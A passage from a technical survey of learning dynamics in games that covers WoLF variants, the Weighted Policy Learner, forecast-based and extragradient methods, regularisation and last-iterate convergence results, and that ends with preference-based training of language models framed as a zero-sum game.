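| 1.1 | 95% | 83% | 36 |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 5 |
| 4 | 50% | 6% | 2.5 |

In matching pennies with a ratio of 2, players who start at (0.5, 0.8) pass through (0.71, 0.5), (0.5, 0.35) and (0.39, 0.5), and complete the turn at (0.5, 0.575). Under IGA they would return to (0.5, 0.8).

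Differentiating H gives

dH/dt = −2(l_max − l_min)·|uu'|·|xy|

so H falls at every moment except when a player passes through its equilibrium strategy. Sliding along an edge of the square also lowers H, so paths from all starting points reach the centre.

The formula also shows that no other choice of multipliers between l_min and l_max makes H fall faster at any moment. *Convergent Gradient Ascent in General-Sum Games* (Banerjee and Peng, 2002) uses control theory to show that WoLF-IGA gives the fastest convergence under some constraints. Banerjee and Peng also propose what they call a more accurate version of the rule, which converges both in self-play and against an IGA player. They derive the learning rates that converge fastest in simulations.

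Finite steps still move play away from the equilibrium, but the change of speed brings it closer by much more. In matching pennies, with η = 0.01 and multipliers of 1 and 2, the finite steps add about 19% to the distance from the equilibrium per turn. The change of speed cuts the distance to a quarter per turn, so overall it falls by about 70%.

### Convergence in every two-action game

Bowling proved that if both players follow WoLF-IGA, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game. For cyclic games, Singh and colleagues had proved convergence only of the average payoffs. For all other two-action games, their argument depends on the direction in which each probability moves, not its speed, so it also applies to WoLF-IGA.

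A cyclic game converges even if only one player varies its speed of learning. If the column player uses plain IGA, only the row player's changes of speed shrink the path, so each turn around the equilibrium multiplies the distance to it by l_min/l_max instead of by the square of that ratio. If l_max is twice l_min, the distance halves each turn.

In a game with several equilibria, each player chooses one to compare itself with. The players' choices need not match, and they can affect where play ends. In the Battle of the Sexes, IGA players who start at (0.9, 0.05) both end up at the ballet. Suppose they instead use WoLF-IGA with multipliers of 1 and 2, and both compare themselves with the equilibrium where they go to boxing. The row player's gradient is negative, so it earns more than it would with α = 1 and therefore lowers α slowly. The column player earns less than it would with β = 1,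 so it raises β quickly. As a result, β passes 1/3 before α falls below 2/3, and both players end up at boxing.

### Knowing the equilibrium

The main objection to WoLF-IGA is that it requires a player to know its own equilibrium strategy. In a cyclic game, the row player's equilibrium strategy depends only on the column player's payoffs. Bowling's thesis assumes only that a player knows its own payoffs, from which it can work out the opponent's only in special cases such as zero-sum games. The thesis still calls the equilibrium "not really extra knowledge", arguing that a player can compute it from the known payoffs, but Bowling acknowledges in a later paper that the rule needs the other players' payoffs. WoLF-IGA is therefore not uncoupled, so its convergence doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem.

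Play may not converge if both players rely on an approximate equilibrium strategy. Suppose that in matching pennies both players compare themselves with a strategy of 0.55 instead of 0.5. On a path where neither probability ever exceeds 0.55, each player stays on one side of its reference, so its probability always rises fast and falls slowly. The path closes, as it does with the simpler test in the tricky game. Play that starts further out spirals inward only until it no longer crosses either reference, and then circles forever. If one player has the correct reference, play still converges.

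A player who knows its equilibrium strategy could just play it, but WoLF-IGA has the advantage of also learning a best response to an opponent whose strategy is fixed. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) combines equilibrium play and best responses more directly. Its players compute an equilibrium in advance, play best responses while the others appear to have fixed strategies, and otherwise return to the equilibrium. The method converges in self-play for any number of players and actions, and players need to observe only each other's actions. WoLF-IGA's guarantee, by contrast, requires two players with two actions each, infinitesimal steps and an opponent whose mixed strategy is visible. However, AWESOME players must know the whole game, so their rule is not uncoupled either.

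### Comparing with one's own average

Bowling and Veloso's practical version, WoLF-PHC, replaces the equilibrium strategy with the average of the strategies the player has used so far. In policy hill-climbing (PHC), a player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff, based only on its own rewards, and in each round shifts a fixed amount of probability to the action with the highest estimate. WoLF-PHC makes this shift smaller when the current strategy has a higher estimated payoff than the average strategy.

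The average strategy is a reasonable substitute because IGA's average over a full cycle is the centre of that cycle. But no proof guarantees that the average gets close enough to the centre while the players are changing speed and learning from noisy rewards. A table in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists WoLF-PHC as converging in two-action games, although the survey's text correctly attributes the proof to WoLF-IGA.

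Bowling tested the rule in self-play for a million rounds, with a fast rate twice the slow one. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, plain PHC kept circling, while WoLF-PHC spiralled towards the equilibrium. WoLF-PHC also converged against plain PHC in rock-paper-scissors, but more slowly. In three-player matching pennies, WoLF-PHC did not converge when the fast rate was twice the slow one, but did when it was three times the slow one. Bowling's explanation is that a change in one player's strategy takes longer to affect that player in return when it has to pass through two others.

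Another experiment tested whether the timing of the fast and slow steps mattered, or just their size. Players trained for a million steps on a small grid version of soccer, and then Bowling fixed their strategies and trained a new opponent to beat each one. Over 50 training runs, WoLF-PHC players did better against these opponents than PHC players that used only the fast rate or only the slow rate.

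### GIGA-WoLF

Bowling later replaced the average with a second strategy that learns more slowly. A GIGA-WoLF player chooses its actions from s_t but also keeps a strategy z_t that it never plays. With payoff vector v_t and projection P, each round has three steps:

1. ŝ_{t+1} = P(s_t + η_t v_t)
2. z_{t+1} = P(z_t + η_t v_t/3)
3. s_{t+1} = ŝ_{t+1} + δ_{t+1}(z_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1})

where δ_{t+1} is the smaller of 1 and |z_{t+1} − z_t| / |z_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|. The last step moves the played strategy towards the slow one by as much as the slow one has just moved, or until they meet.

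For example, suppose the player has two actions, plays the first with probability 0.50, and the gradient step is 0.03. If the slow strategy is at 0.60, it moves to 0.61, and the played strategy goes to 0.53 and then to 0.54. If the slow strategy is at 0.40, it moves to 0.41, and the played strategy goes to 0.53 and then back to 0.52. The played strategy moves a total of 0.04 when the slow strategy earns more than it does, and 0.02 when the slow strategy earns less. GIGA-WoLF therefore learns twice as fast when losing as when winning, and needs no information about the opponent's payoffs.

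With n actions, payoffs no larger than r_max in size and η_t = 1/√t, Bowling's regret bound is

R(T) ≤ 2√T + n·r_max²(2√T − 1)

which is twice the bound for GIGA. The proof first shows that the played strategy can't fall behind the slow one by more than GIGA's bound. It then applies the same bound to the slow strategy's regret against the best fixed action. But the slow strategy takes steps only a third as large, which changes the constants in Zinkevich's argument. Allowing for this gives 4√T + (4/3)n·r_max²(√T − ½). This is still of order √T, so the average regret still goes to zero whatever the opponent does.

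The convergence theorem is much narrower, covering two-action games in which one player uses GIGA-WoLF and the other uses GIGA, in the limit of infinitesimal steps. In a cyclic game, if α stays on one side of the slow strategy for a whole turn, the path closes without shrinking. But the slow strategy moves half as far as α when α moves away from it and only a quarter as far when α moves towards it, so the slow strategy drifts towards the path until the two cross. From then on, the distance from the centre falls by at least 42% within a few half-turns, and repeating the argument gives convergence. Bowling did not prove convergence for two GIGA-WoLF players, because the proof would need an impractical number of cases.

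In Bowling's experiments, two GIGA-WoLF players converged in matching pennies, the tricky game, rock-paper-scissors and a version of the Blotto game with four actions for one player and five for the other. The exceptions were Shapley's game and three-player matching pennies. GIGA-WoLF's fast speed is only twice its slow one, and WoLF-PHC had also failed in the three-player game at that ratio.

When GIGA-WoLF played against GIGA, it won more than it lost on the way to the equilibrium, in both rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. Bowling left this unexplained, but the formula for IGA's total payoff accounts for it. In matching pennies, while play stays inside the square, an IGA player's total winnings are half the change in the square of its distance from its equilibrium strategy, whatever its opponent does. If the opponent's changes of speed bring play to the centre, that distance falls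 to zero, so the IGA player loses overall. If it starts at a distance of 0.3, it loses 0.045, or 45 pennies at a step size of 0.001.

### The Weighted Policy Learner

Abdallah and Lesser (2014), in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, dropped the reference strategy. Their Weighted Policy Learner (WPL) multiplies an action's gradient by 1 − p if the gradient is positive and by p if it is negative, where p is the action's current probability. A player therefore slows down as it approaches an edge of the square. The centre of a cyclic game is inside the square, so players usually slow down as they move away from the centre.

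Abdallah and Lesser could not solve the resulting nonlinear equations analytically, so they had no proof of convergence. They solved the equations numerically for 100 positions of the equilibrium, with 157 starting points on the edges of the square for each position. Every path spiralled in to the equilibrium.

A short proof does exist. In matching pennies, the WPL equations are dx/dt = 2y − 4x|y| and dy/dt = −2x − 4y|x|, which gives

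d(x² + y²)/dt = −8|xy|(|x| + |y|)

The distance from the equilibrium therefore falls except when one player is passing through ½. For any other cyclic game, let A be 1 − α* while the row player's gradient is positive and α* while it is negative, and define B in the same way for the column player, using β*. Then |u|A·y² + |u'|B·x² changes at the rate

−2|uu'|(A·y²|x| + B·x²|y|)

which is negative except when a player is at its equilibrium strategy. WPL players therefore converge in every cyclic two-action game.

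WPL is uncoupled, but it doesn't contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which covers only smooth rules that converge exponentially. A WPL player's speed has a kink where the player's gradient changes sign, and WPL converges more slowly than exponentially. Close to the centre, players move fast in one direction and slowly in the other. This alone would produce closed paths, and only the small differences in the players' positions move them inward.

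Abdallah and Lesser found that WoLF-IGA was only slightly closer to the equilibrium than WPL after one turn, but the ratio between their distances grows quickly with more turns. In matching pennies, WPL players who start 0.3 from the equilibrium are about 0.12 away after one turn and 0.018 away after ten. WoLF-IGA players with a speed ratio of 2 who start at the same distance are 0.075 away after one turn and less than a millionth away after ten.

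### Where the experiments disagree

Abdallah and Lesser compared the practical rules using ten runs of each two-action game, with constant learning rates. The table combines their results with Bowling's.

| Game | WoLF-PHC | GIGA-WoLF | WPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | converged for Bowling; varied between runs for Abdallah and Lesser | converged | converged |
| Tricky game | failed for Abdallah and Lesser | converged | converged, and faster |
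| Rock-paper-scissors | converged | converged, but not when players used only the latest reward | converged |
| Shapley's game | not reported | cycled | converged when players used only the latest reward |
| Three-player matching pennies | converged with a speed ratio of 3, not 2 | cycled | not tested |

The papers disagree most clearly about the tricky game. Bowling says GIGA-WoLF's results were nearly identical to WoLF-PHC's in the same games, but Abdallah and Lesser report that WoLF-PHC failed to converge in the tricky game. Bowling's learning rates shrank over time and theirs did not, which may explain the difference. Their paper also writes GIGA-WoLF's second step with the played strategy where Bowling uses the slow one, so if their program did the same, they tested a different rule.

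WPL's success in Shapley's game depends on how players estimate payoffs. It converged when each player estimated an action's value from its latest reward alone. But Abdallah and Lesser found that estimating values this way led WPL far from equilibrium in a game whose equilibrium probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85. They calculated that if the column player in this game always plays its first action with probability 0.7, the row player settles at a probability of about 0.75, even though its best response is 1. This bias can't show up in Shapley's game, because its equilibrium gives all three actions the same probability.

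Their largest experiment had 100 agents on a 10 × 10 grid. Tasks arrived near the middle, and each agent could carry out a task or pass it to a neighbour. The agents observed only how long each task had taken. GIGA did not converge. The average task eventually took around 100 time units with GIGA-WoLF and around 70 with WPL. The agents again used only the latest reward, a setting that had helped WPL and hurt GIGA-WoLF in the smaller games, so the experiment doesn't establish which rule is better when each has suitable settings.

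### A larger comparison and current use

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) used a platform called MALT to test a much wider range of games. The study paired 11 algorithms with one another and with themselves in 600 games with two to ten actions per player. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and the results come from the last 10,000. GIGA-WoLF was the only WoLF rule included.

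Q-learning, which estimates each action's payoff and mostly plays the one with the highest estimate, earned significantly more than GIGA-WoLF, even though it was not designed for games against other learners. GIGA-WoLF settled on stable frequencies of actions in 87% of its matches, the lowest rate of any algorithm. It had negative regret more often than any other algorithm, in 5.8% of matches, but this means little because no algorithm's average regret was below −0.000002.

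The step sizes put GIGA-WoLF at a serious disadvantage in these tests. The paper took them from Bowling, who had chosen them to draw smooth curves over a million rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, they add up to only about 4.6 units of time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, as in the comparison, two GIGA-WoLF players need about 6.7 units to complete one turn in matching pennies. The runs would have ended before the players finished their first turn, so the results give little evidence of how well the rule converges.

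Researchers still use these rules as standard examples. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists WoLF-IGA, WoLF-PHC and GIGA-WoLF as ways to make learners more predictable to one another, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents WoLF-IGA's contraction per turn. Both rely on Bowling's original work for their guarantees. Bowling suggests that WoLF-IGA may be a limited form of the older extragradient method, in which players use the gradient from one step ahead.

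## Changing the direction of the step

WoLF-IGA and related rules change how fast a player moves, but each player still follows the sign of its gradient. Other rules modify the gradient a player follows, so the player can turn back before its actual gradient reverses. IGA cycles because the diagonal entries of its matrix of effects are zero. A rule can make them negative by having each player respond to a forecast of the other's strategy, or by pulling each strategy towards a fixed reference strategy.

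### Responding to a forecast

Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, augmented gradient ascent with a forecast. Under their rule, IGA-PP, the row player assumes that the column player will keep following its gradient for a short time γ, the prediction length. It then responds to β + γ ∂V_c/∂β instead of β, and the column player does the same in reverse. Measured from the centre, the forecasts are y + γu'x and x + γuy, so

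dx/dt = u(y + γu'x) = γuu'x + uy

dy/dt = u'(x + γuy) = u'x + γuu'y

Both diagonal entries are now γuu', which is negative in a cyclic game. The eigenvalues are γuu' ± √(uu'), so the players circle with the same period as before, but

dH/dt = −2γ|uu'|H

and the ellipse becomes an inward spiral. In matching pennies with γ = 0.1, players who start at (0.5, 0.8) are only 0.024 from the equilibrium after one lap.

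Suppose these players are at (0.7, 0.6). The row player's current gradient is 0.4, but the column player is about to show heads less often. The forecast for β is 0.52, which cuts the row player's gradient to 0.08. If β were 0.55, the forecast would be 0.47, and the row player would already be turning back. Once β falls to 0.4, the forecast is 0.32, and the row player returns at a speed of 0.72 instead of 0.4. Like WoLF-IGA, the rule slows players as they move away from the equilibrium and speeds them up as they return. It doesn't need an equilibrium strategy for comparison, but it does need the column player's gradient, which depends on the column player's payoffs.

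If only the row player forecasts, only one diagonal entry changes, and the spiral shrinks at half the rate.

Forecasting too far ahead can also do harm. Suppose the players in a common-interest game each earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and they are at (1, 0), where they never match. Each player's gradient points toward switching. But if γ is above ½, each expects the other to switch far enough that staying put looks better, so neither moves.

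### Finite steps

*Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games* (Song, Wang and Zhang, 2019) applies this idea to discrete rounds in a rule called GA-SPP. Each player forecasts the other's strategy with a gradient step of length γ, projects the forecast back to valid probabilities, and then takes its own step of length η against that forecast. If the forecasts differ from the current strategies but neither player moves, as in the example above, the players shorten γ and try again.

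The projection matters even for short forecasts. One of Song and colleagues' test games has two actions for the row player and three for the column player, whose third action is always worse than the others. In equilibrium, the column player plays each of its first two actions half the time. An unprojected forecast gives the third action a negative probability, and the row player responds to this impossible strategy. Calculating the resting point from the payoffs gives the column player's first action a probability of 0.56 when γ = 0.01 and 0.996 when γ = 0.1. In Song and colleagues' simulations of this game, IGA-PP settled away from equilibrium, while GA-SPP reached it.

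Inside the square, each round of a cyclic game multiplies H by

(1 − ηγ|uu'|)² + η²|uu'|

The second term is the usual outward drift from finite steps. The inward pull from the forecast easily outweighs this drift when γ is much larger than η. In matching pennies with η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium halves about every 435 rounds.

Song and colleagues state that GA-SPP converges to a Nash equilibrium in every two-action game, in every zero-sum game, and in some other games where one player has two actions. They require both γ and η to be below 1/(δ_r + δ_c), where δ_r and δ_c are the differences between each player's highest and lowest payoffs. For matching pennies, both must be below ¼.

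These conditions aren't quite sufficient, because they don't restrict the ratio of γ to η. In matching pennies, the conditions allow η = 0.2 and γ = 0.05, but the formula gives 1.35, so play spirals outward. In cyclic two-action games, this doesn't happen if the forecast is at least as long as the step, as it was in all the paper's experiments.

They also state that one forecasting player is enough when the other uses plain gradient ascent, but they omit the proof. Here γ must be strictly larger than η. If γ equals η, the row player's forecast is the column player's next strategy, so play is identical to taking turns, and the players circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

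### Extragradient and optimistic steps

Setting γ equal to η gives the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976. Both players take a trial step, measure their gradients at the trial point, and then go back and take the real step with those gradients. With a = η²|uu'|, the formula above becomes

H_{k+1} = (1 − a + a²)H_k

In matching pennies with η = 0.1, a is 0.16 and each round multiplies H by about 0.87, whereas plain gradient ascent would multiply it by 1.16.

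In *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019), Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues describe the extragradient method as an approximation to the proximal point method, in which each player uses the gradient at the point where the step will end. In a cyclic game, a proximal step is a plain gradient step run backwards, so it divides H by 1 + a. The extragradient step matches the first three terms of the expansion 1/(1 + a) = 1 − a + a² − a³ + …. Further trial steps would bring the rule closer to the proximal one, but Azizian and colleagues prove that they would not make it significantly faster.

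A trial step costs an extra gradient, and the players have to try out strategies that they don't mean to keep. The *optimistic* step avoids this by using the previous round. If g_k is a player's gradient in round k, the player moves by

η[g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1})] = η(2g_k − g_{k−1})

The bracket assumes that the gradient will change next round by as much as it did in the last one. For the row player, that change is u times the column player's latest move, or u(β_k − β_{k−1}). When steps are small, this move is about ηu'x, so the extra term is about η times ηuu'x, just as if γ were η. The row player infers the column player's movement from its own payoffs, so it never needs to know the column player's payoffs.

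| Rule | H after one round | In matching pennies with η = 0.1 | Step sizes that converge in matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 1 + a | 1.16 | none |
| Extragradient | 1 − a + a² | 0.87 | below 0.25 |
| Optimistic, in the long run | (1 + √(1 − 4a))/2, for a below ¼ | 0.80 | below about 0.144 |
| Proximal point | 1/(1 + a) | 0.86 | all |

The optimistic rule is uncoupled, but Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem excludes it because it remembers an earlier round.

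Azizian and colleagues also analyse *consensus optimization*, in which the players add a second term that reduces the size of everyone's gradients. In matching pennies, this produces the same inward pull as a forecast. The two methods differ in a coordination game, because the gradients are also zero at the mixed equilibrium. A forecast strengthens the push away from that point, while a large enough consensus term makes it attracting. In the Battle of the Sexes, the consensus term could hold the players at the mixed equilibrium, where they often choose different events.

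### Games in which forecasts fail

Outside cyclic two-action games, a forecast of length γ changes each eigenvalue λ of the motion near an equilibrium to λ + γλ². If λ is imaginary, λ² is negative and any short forecast helps. In Shapley's game, where displacements grow like e^(t/2), the growth rate becomes (1 − γ)/2, so the forecast must be longer than 1 to reverse the growth. Song and colleagues used γ = 3, well above the limit in their theorem, and both GA-SPP and IGA-PP converged in this game, while GIGA-WoLF cycled. Extragradient and optimistic players with ordinary small steps have γ = η, so they still move away from the equilibrium.

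Forecasting fails in three-player matching pennies, however long the forecast. GA-SPP failed there with γ = 0.3, and Song and colleagues suggest that the motion is nonlinear and chaotic. A simpler explanation is that the diagonal entries stay at zero whatever the value of γ. With two players, the diagonal entry γuu' exists because each player affects the other, so a player's own displacement affects its step through the forecast. In the three-player game, each player influences one opponent and is influenced by the other, so the product of the two influences is zero for every pair. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, zero diagonal entries rule out exponential convergence.

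### How fast the strategies converge

In larger zero-sum games, learners also have to handle the boundary of the strategy space. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved that the strategies themselves converge under optimistic multiplicative weights, which replaces the current payoff vector v_k with 2v_k − v_{k−1}. They assumed a unique equilibrium, a small enough step, and equal starting probabilities on all of each player's actions, and they gave no rate of convergence. Wei and co-authors later proved that the distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round.

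That factor depends on the game. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a guarantee that depends only on the number of actions, a duality gap of order 1/√t for extragradient and optimistic gradient ascent. The paper calls this the best known rate for all zero-sum games, but others had already reached 1/t with accelerated versions of the optimistic step.

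Their own rule is an extragradient form of multiplicative weights with a very long trial step, which makes the trial strategy nearly a best response, and a short real step. They prove that the duality gap shrinks geometrically until play reaches an approximate equilibrium, and that play then converges to the exact equilibrium if it is unique and the real step is small enough. In their experiments, the rule performed as well as or better than optimistic gradient ascent. They also prove that it is not a no-regret rule, so a player who uses it loses the usual guarantee against other kinds of opponent.

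Optimistic multiplicative weights can be extremely slow. Cai and co-authors showed in 2024 that for every number of rounds, some two-action game keeps the players a fixed distance from equilibrium until then. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace this to what happens near the edges, and one can see the mechanism in the two-action equations. Under the replicator dynamics α moves at α(1 − α) times its gradient, so a forecast of length γ expects β to change by only γβ(1 − β)u'x. Measure the distance from the equilibrium by the relative entropy, which for each player is the sum of p* ln(p*/p) over its actions, where p* is an action's equilibrium probability and p its current one. In a zero-sum game without forecasts this distance is constant, and with them it falls at the rate

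γu²[β(1 − β)x² + α(1 − α)y²]

When both strategies are close to pure, both products are tiny and the forecast has almost no effect. The players barely respond to each other, so they have little movement to anticipate.

How close the players get to the edge depends on the equilibrium. An action with equilibrium probability δ and current probability p adds only δ ln(δ/p) to the distance, so when δ is small, p can become tiny before the distance is large. Suppose each player has two actions, one with equilibrium probability 0.1, and both players start at ½. The probability of that action can then fall to about 0.00002 during a cycle. If its equilibrium probability is 0.01, it can fall to about 10⁻⁵⁸.

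For games whose only equilibrium uses every action, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the relative entropy after T rounds is at most of order exp(−T·e^(−1/δ)), leaving out constants, where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on δ. Even the best of the first T strategy pairs can be far from the equilibrium, but it may still be hard to exploit. In two-action games, the smallest duality gap in the first T rounds is of order 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of δ.

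*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from a few months earlier, appears to contradict this result. It proved that the number of rounds the same rule needs grows only like a power of 1/δ and of another constant of the game. The bounds seem to differ because Chen and colleagues allow an initial period before the geometric rate begins, while a single rate that holds from the first round has to cover the slowest stretches near the edge. Those stretches end because, once a rarely played action becomes advantageous, its probability grows exponentially. Even from 10⁻⁵⁸, it needs only enough rounds to multiply by *e* about 130 times.

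In October 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues extended geometric convergence to harmonic games with any number of players, including those in which they showed that the unmodified rule moves away from equilibrium. Their theorem covers the optimistic and extragradient versions of rules that keep cumulative scores. It requires:

- a penalty that becomes infinitely steep at the edges, which rules out gradient ascent with projection
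- a start at which every action has positive probability
- a fixed step of at most 1/880, and smaller still if the payoffs are large or the players' weights differ
- a condition that excludes certain degenerate equilibria, which games built from two-player interactions always satisfy

When the game has many equilibria, the theorem shows that the players reach the one closest to their starting point, in a weighted version of the relative entropy, among those that satisfy the harmonic identity. The result covers every cyclic two-action game, including those that aren't zero-sum, like the tricky game. However, it guarantees only slow convergence. The distance falls like exp(−cη²t), where c depends on the game and the starting point, and η² is about a millionth at the largest permitted step.

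Fasoulakis and colleagues say the results are less clear beyond these classes. They list positive results for potential games and zero-sum games on networks. Shapley's game shows that small optimistic steps don't always lead to a Nash equilibrium.

### When the gradients are noisy

Nearly all of these theorems assume exact gradients. Sampling does particular damage to an optimistic player because the inward pull is so weak. Suppose players in matching pennies see only each other's actions. Let R² be the squared distance from the equilibrium, leaving aside the latest correction for the forecast. Away from the edges, each round changes it on average by

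8η² − 32η²R²

The first term is the same as for plain gradient ascent, and the second comes from the forecast. The two terms balance at R = ½, the distance from the equilibrium to the nearest edge. Both contain η², so smaller steps slow the players down without bringing them any closer to the equilibrium.

The forecast's pull is proportional to ηγ, so a forecast longer than the step would help. Fasoulakis and colleagues mention earlier work that successfully used two different step lengths with noisy gradients.

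### A pull towards a reference strategy

Regularisation uses the same kind of penalty that turned the circles of matching pennies into inward spirals, but measures the distance from a reference strategy instead of the centre. If the penalty has strength μ and the reference pair is at (x_ref, y_ref), measured from the centre, then

dx/dt = uy − μ(x − x_ref)

dy/dt = u'x − μ(y − y_ref)

Both diagonal entries are −μ, so play in a cyclic game still spirals inward, wherever the reference is. Neither player needs to know anything about the other's payoffs.

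The spiral usually ends in the wrong place, however. Setting both speeds to zero gives

x = μ(μx_ref + uy_ref)/(μ² + |uu'|)

y = μ(μy_ref + u'x_ref)/(μ² + |uu'|)

which is the centre only if the reference is too. In matching pennies with μ = 1 and a reference of (0.5, 0.8), the players settle at (0.571, 0.518). Measured by √H, the resting point's distance from the centre is the reference's distance times μ/√(μ² + |uu'|), here about 0.24.

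A weaker pull leaves a smaller error, but it also damps the circling more slowly, and with finite steps it may not damp the circling at all. The pull overcomes the outward drift only if 2μ exceeds η(μ² + |uu'|). With η = 0.01 in matching pennies, μ can't go below about 0.08. Players who want the error to vanish therefore have to shrink their steps as well as the pull, and the pull has to shrink slowly enough to still bring them in. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that two earlier groups proved convergence for methods that reduce the pull every round, but without a rate.

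The alternative is to keep μ fixed and move the reference. The players let the spiral settle, adopt the resting point as their new reference, and start again. In matching pennies with μ = 1:

| Reference | Players settle at | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| (0.500, 0.800) | (0.571, 0.518) | 0.073 |
| (0.571, 0.518) | (0.508, 0.484) | 0.018 |
| (0.508, 0.484) | (0.497, 0.497) | 0.004 |

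Each reset shrinks the distance by the same factor, so the error tends to zero even though the pull never weakens. The reset is exactly a proximal step of length 1/μ, and it divides H by 1 + |uu'|/μ². Forecasts and moving references therefore both approximate proximal steps. An extragradient player approximates a short step with a single trial move, while a regularised player approximates a long step with many small moves.

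### Recent results for perturbed gradients

Abe and colleagues study this method in monotone games, where the product that defines strict monotonicity may also be zero, as it is in every zero-sum matrix game. An earlier version, which resets the reference to the current strategy at regular intervals, shrinks the gap, a measure of how far play is from equilibrium, at a rate of about 1/√T. Their improved version, GABP, mixes the starting strategy into the reference. After k − 1 resets, the starting strategy has weight 1/(k + 1) and the strategy from the latest reset has the rest. This improves the guaranteed rate to about 1/T, and each player's regret grows no faster than (ln T)².

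The improvement is in the worst-case guarantee. In matching pennies, the extra term slows convergence because the starting strategy keeps pulling the players away from the equilibrium. If they settle fully before each reset, their distance from the equilibrium after k resets is roughly 0.075/k, with μ = 1 and the start used above. Without the extra term, the distance falls to a quarter of its previous value with each reset. After 20 resets, it would be about 0.004 with the extra term and 10⁻¹³ without it.

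Regularisation handles noise better than optimism does. In matching pennies with sampled actions, a pull of μ reduces the squared distance R² from the resting point by about 2ημR² per round, while the steps add the same 8η² as before. The two effects balance at R² = 4η/μ, so smaller steps do bring the players closer. With η = 0.001 and μ = 1, they typically stay within about 0.06 of the resting point. For noisy gradients in general, Abe and colleagues prove a rate of about T^(−1/7), improving on T^(−1/10) for the earlier version. Even at the new rate, a guarantee ten times tighter takes ten million times as many rounds. In their experiments, GABP matched or beat optimistic gradient ascent with and without noise.

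In zero-sum games, players who see only their own payoffs can do better than that by playing close to a running average of strategies. Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, divide play into longer and longer phases. In each phase, a player stays near the average of the strategies recommended by an optimistic rule and tries small variations to estimate its payoffs. The average approaches equilibrium, so the strategies in play do too. However, this method requires each player to observe the expected payoff of the mixed strategies, rather than the result of a single random draw. For matrix games with random draws, the paper cites a rate of T^(−1/5) and a proof that no rule can converge faster than T^(−1/3).

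| Method for zero-sum games | What a player observes | Guaranteed gap after T rounds, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient or optimistic gradient ascent | exact gradients | T^(−1/2) |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, if some equilibrium uses every action | exact gradients | geometric after a slow start |
| GABP | exact gradients | T^(−1) |
| GABP | noisy gradients | T^(−1/7), on average |
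| Phases around a running average | its own expected payoff | T^(−1/4) |

Regularised methods have extra settings to tune: the strength of the pull and the time between resets. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, show how this can go wrong when the game changes. In a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs drifted continuously, regularised replicator dynamics made large swings around the moving equilibrium, while the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older rule without a reference, stayed closer to it. That rule shifts probability towards every action whose payoff is above the player's current average. With two actions, it multiplies the gradient by (1 − α)² when α is rising and by α² when α is falling, so it is closely related to WPL and works by changing speeds. With noisy payoffs, their theorem guarantees only that play ends up in a neighbourhood of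 equilibrium whose size depends on the noise.

### Training language models from comparisons

Developers often train a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. The usual method gives each response a single score, and a higher score means people are more likely to prefer it. Single scores can't represent preferences that go in a circle. For example, if a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

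In 2023, Munos and co-authors proposed treating the problem as a zero-sum game instead. Two players each choose a response, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other player's, minus ½. An equilibrium strategy is one whose responses people prefer at least half the time against any alternative. In the example, this strategy chooses each response with probability one third.

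Chen and colleagues explain that convergence of the strategies themselves matters here because, to use a time average, a developer would have to store and combine many versions of a large model. Gradient ascent with projection is also impractical, because a neural network doesn't hold its probabilities as a list that can be projected. Most existing methods therefore add a pull towards a reference model, so they converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. Others adapt the extragradient step, or approach the original equilibrium at a rate that depends on a power of the desired accuracy. Optimistic multiplicative weights needs no reference model and converges at a geometric rate in the original game.

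Chen and colleagues tested this on randomly generated preference matrices. With 10 responses and probabilities stored in a table, the duality gap of the optimistic rule shrank geometrically for every matrix, while the gap of the regularised methods stopped shrinking at a level set by the strength of the regularisation. With 100 responses and a small neural network, the optimistic rule still did best, though its gap fluctuated. Three competing methods that solve an inner optimisation problem in each round failed to converge, possibly because Chen and colleagues gave them only ten steps per round to solve it.

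They lacked the computing resources to reproduce the result by fine-tuning an actual language model. The theorem may not apply to language models either, because it requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability. If people favor one response more strongly than another whichever alternative the two are compared with, every equilibrium gives the worse one zero probability. A language model can produce a vast number of these worse responses.
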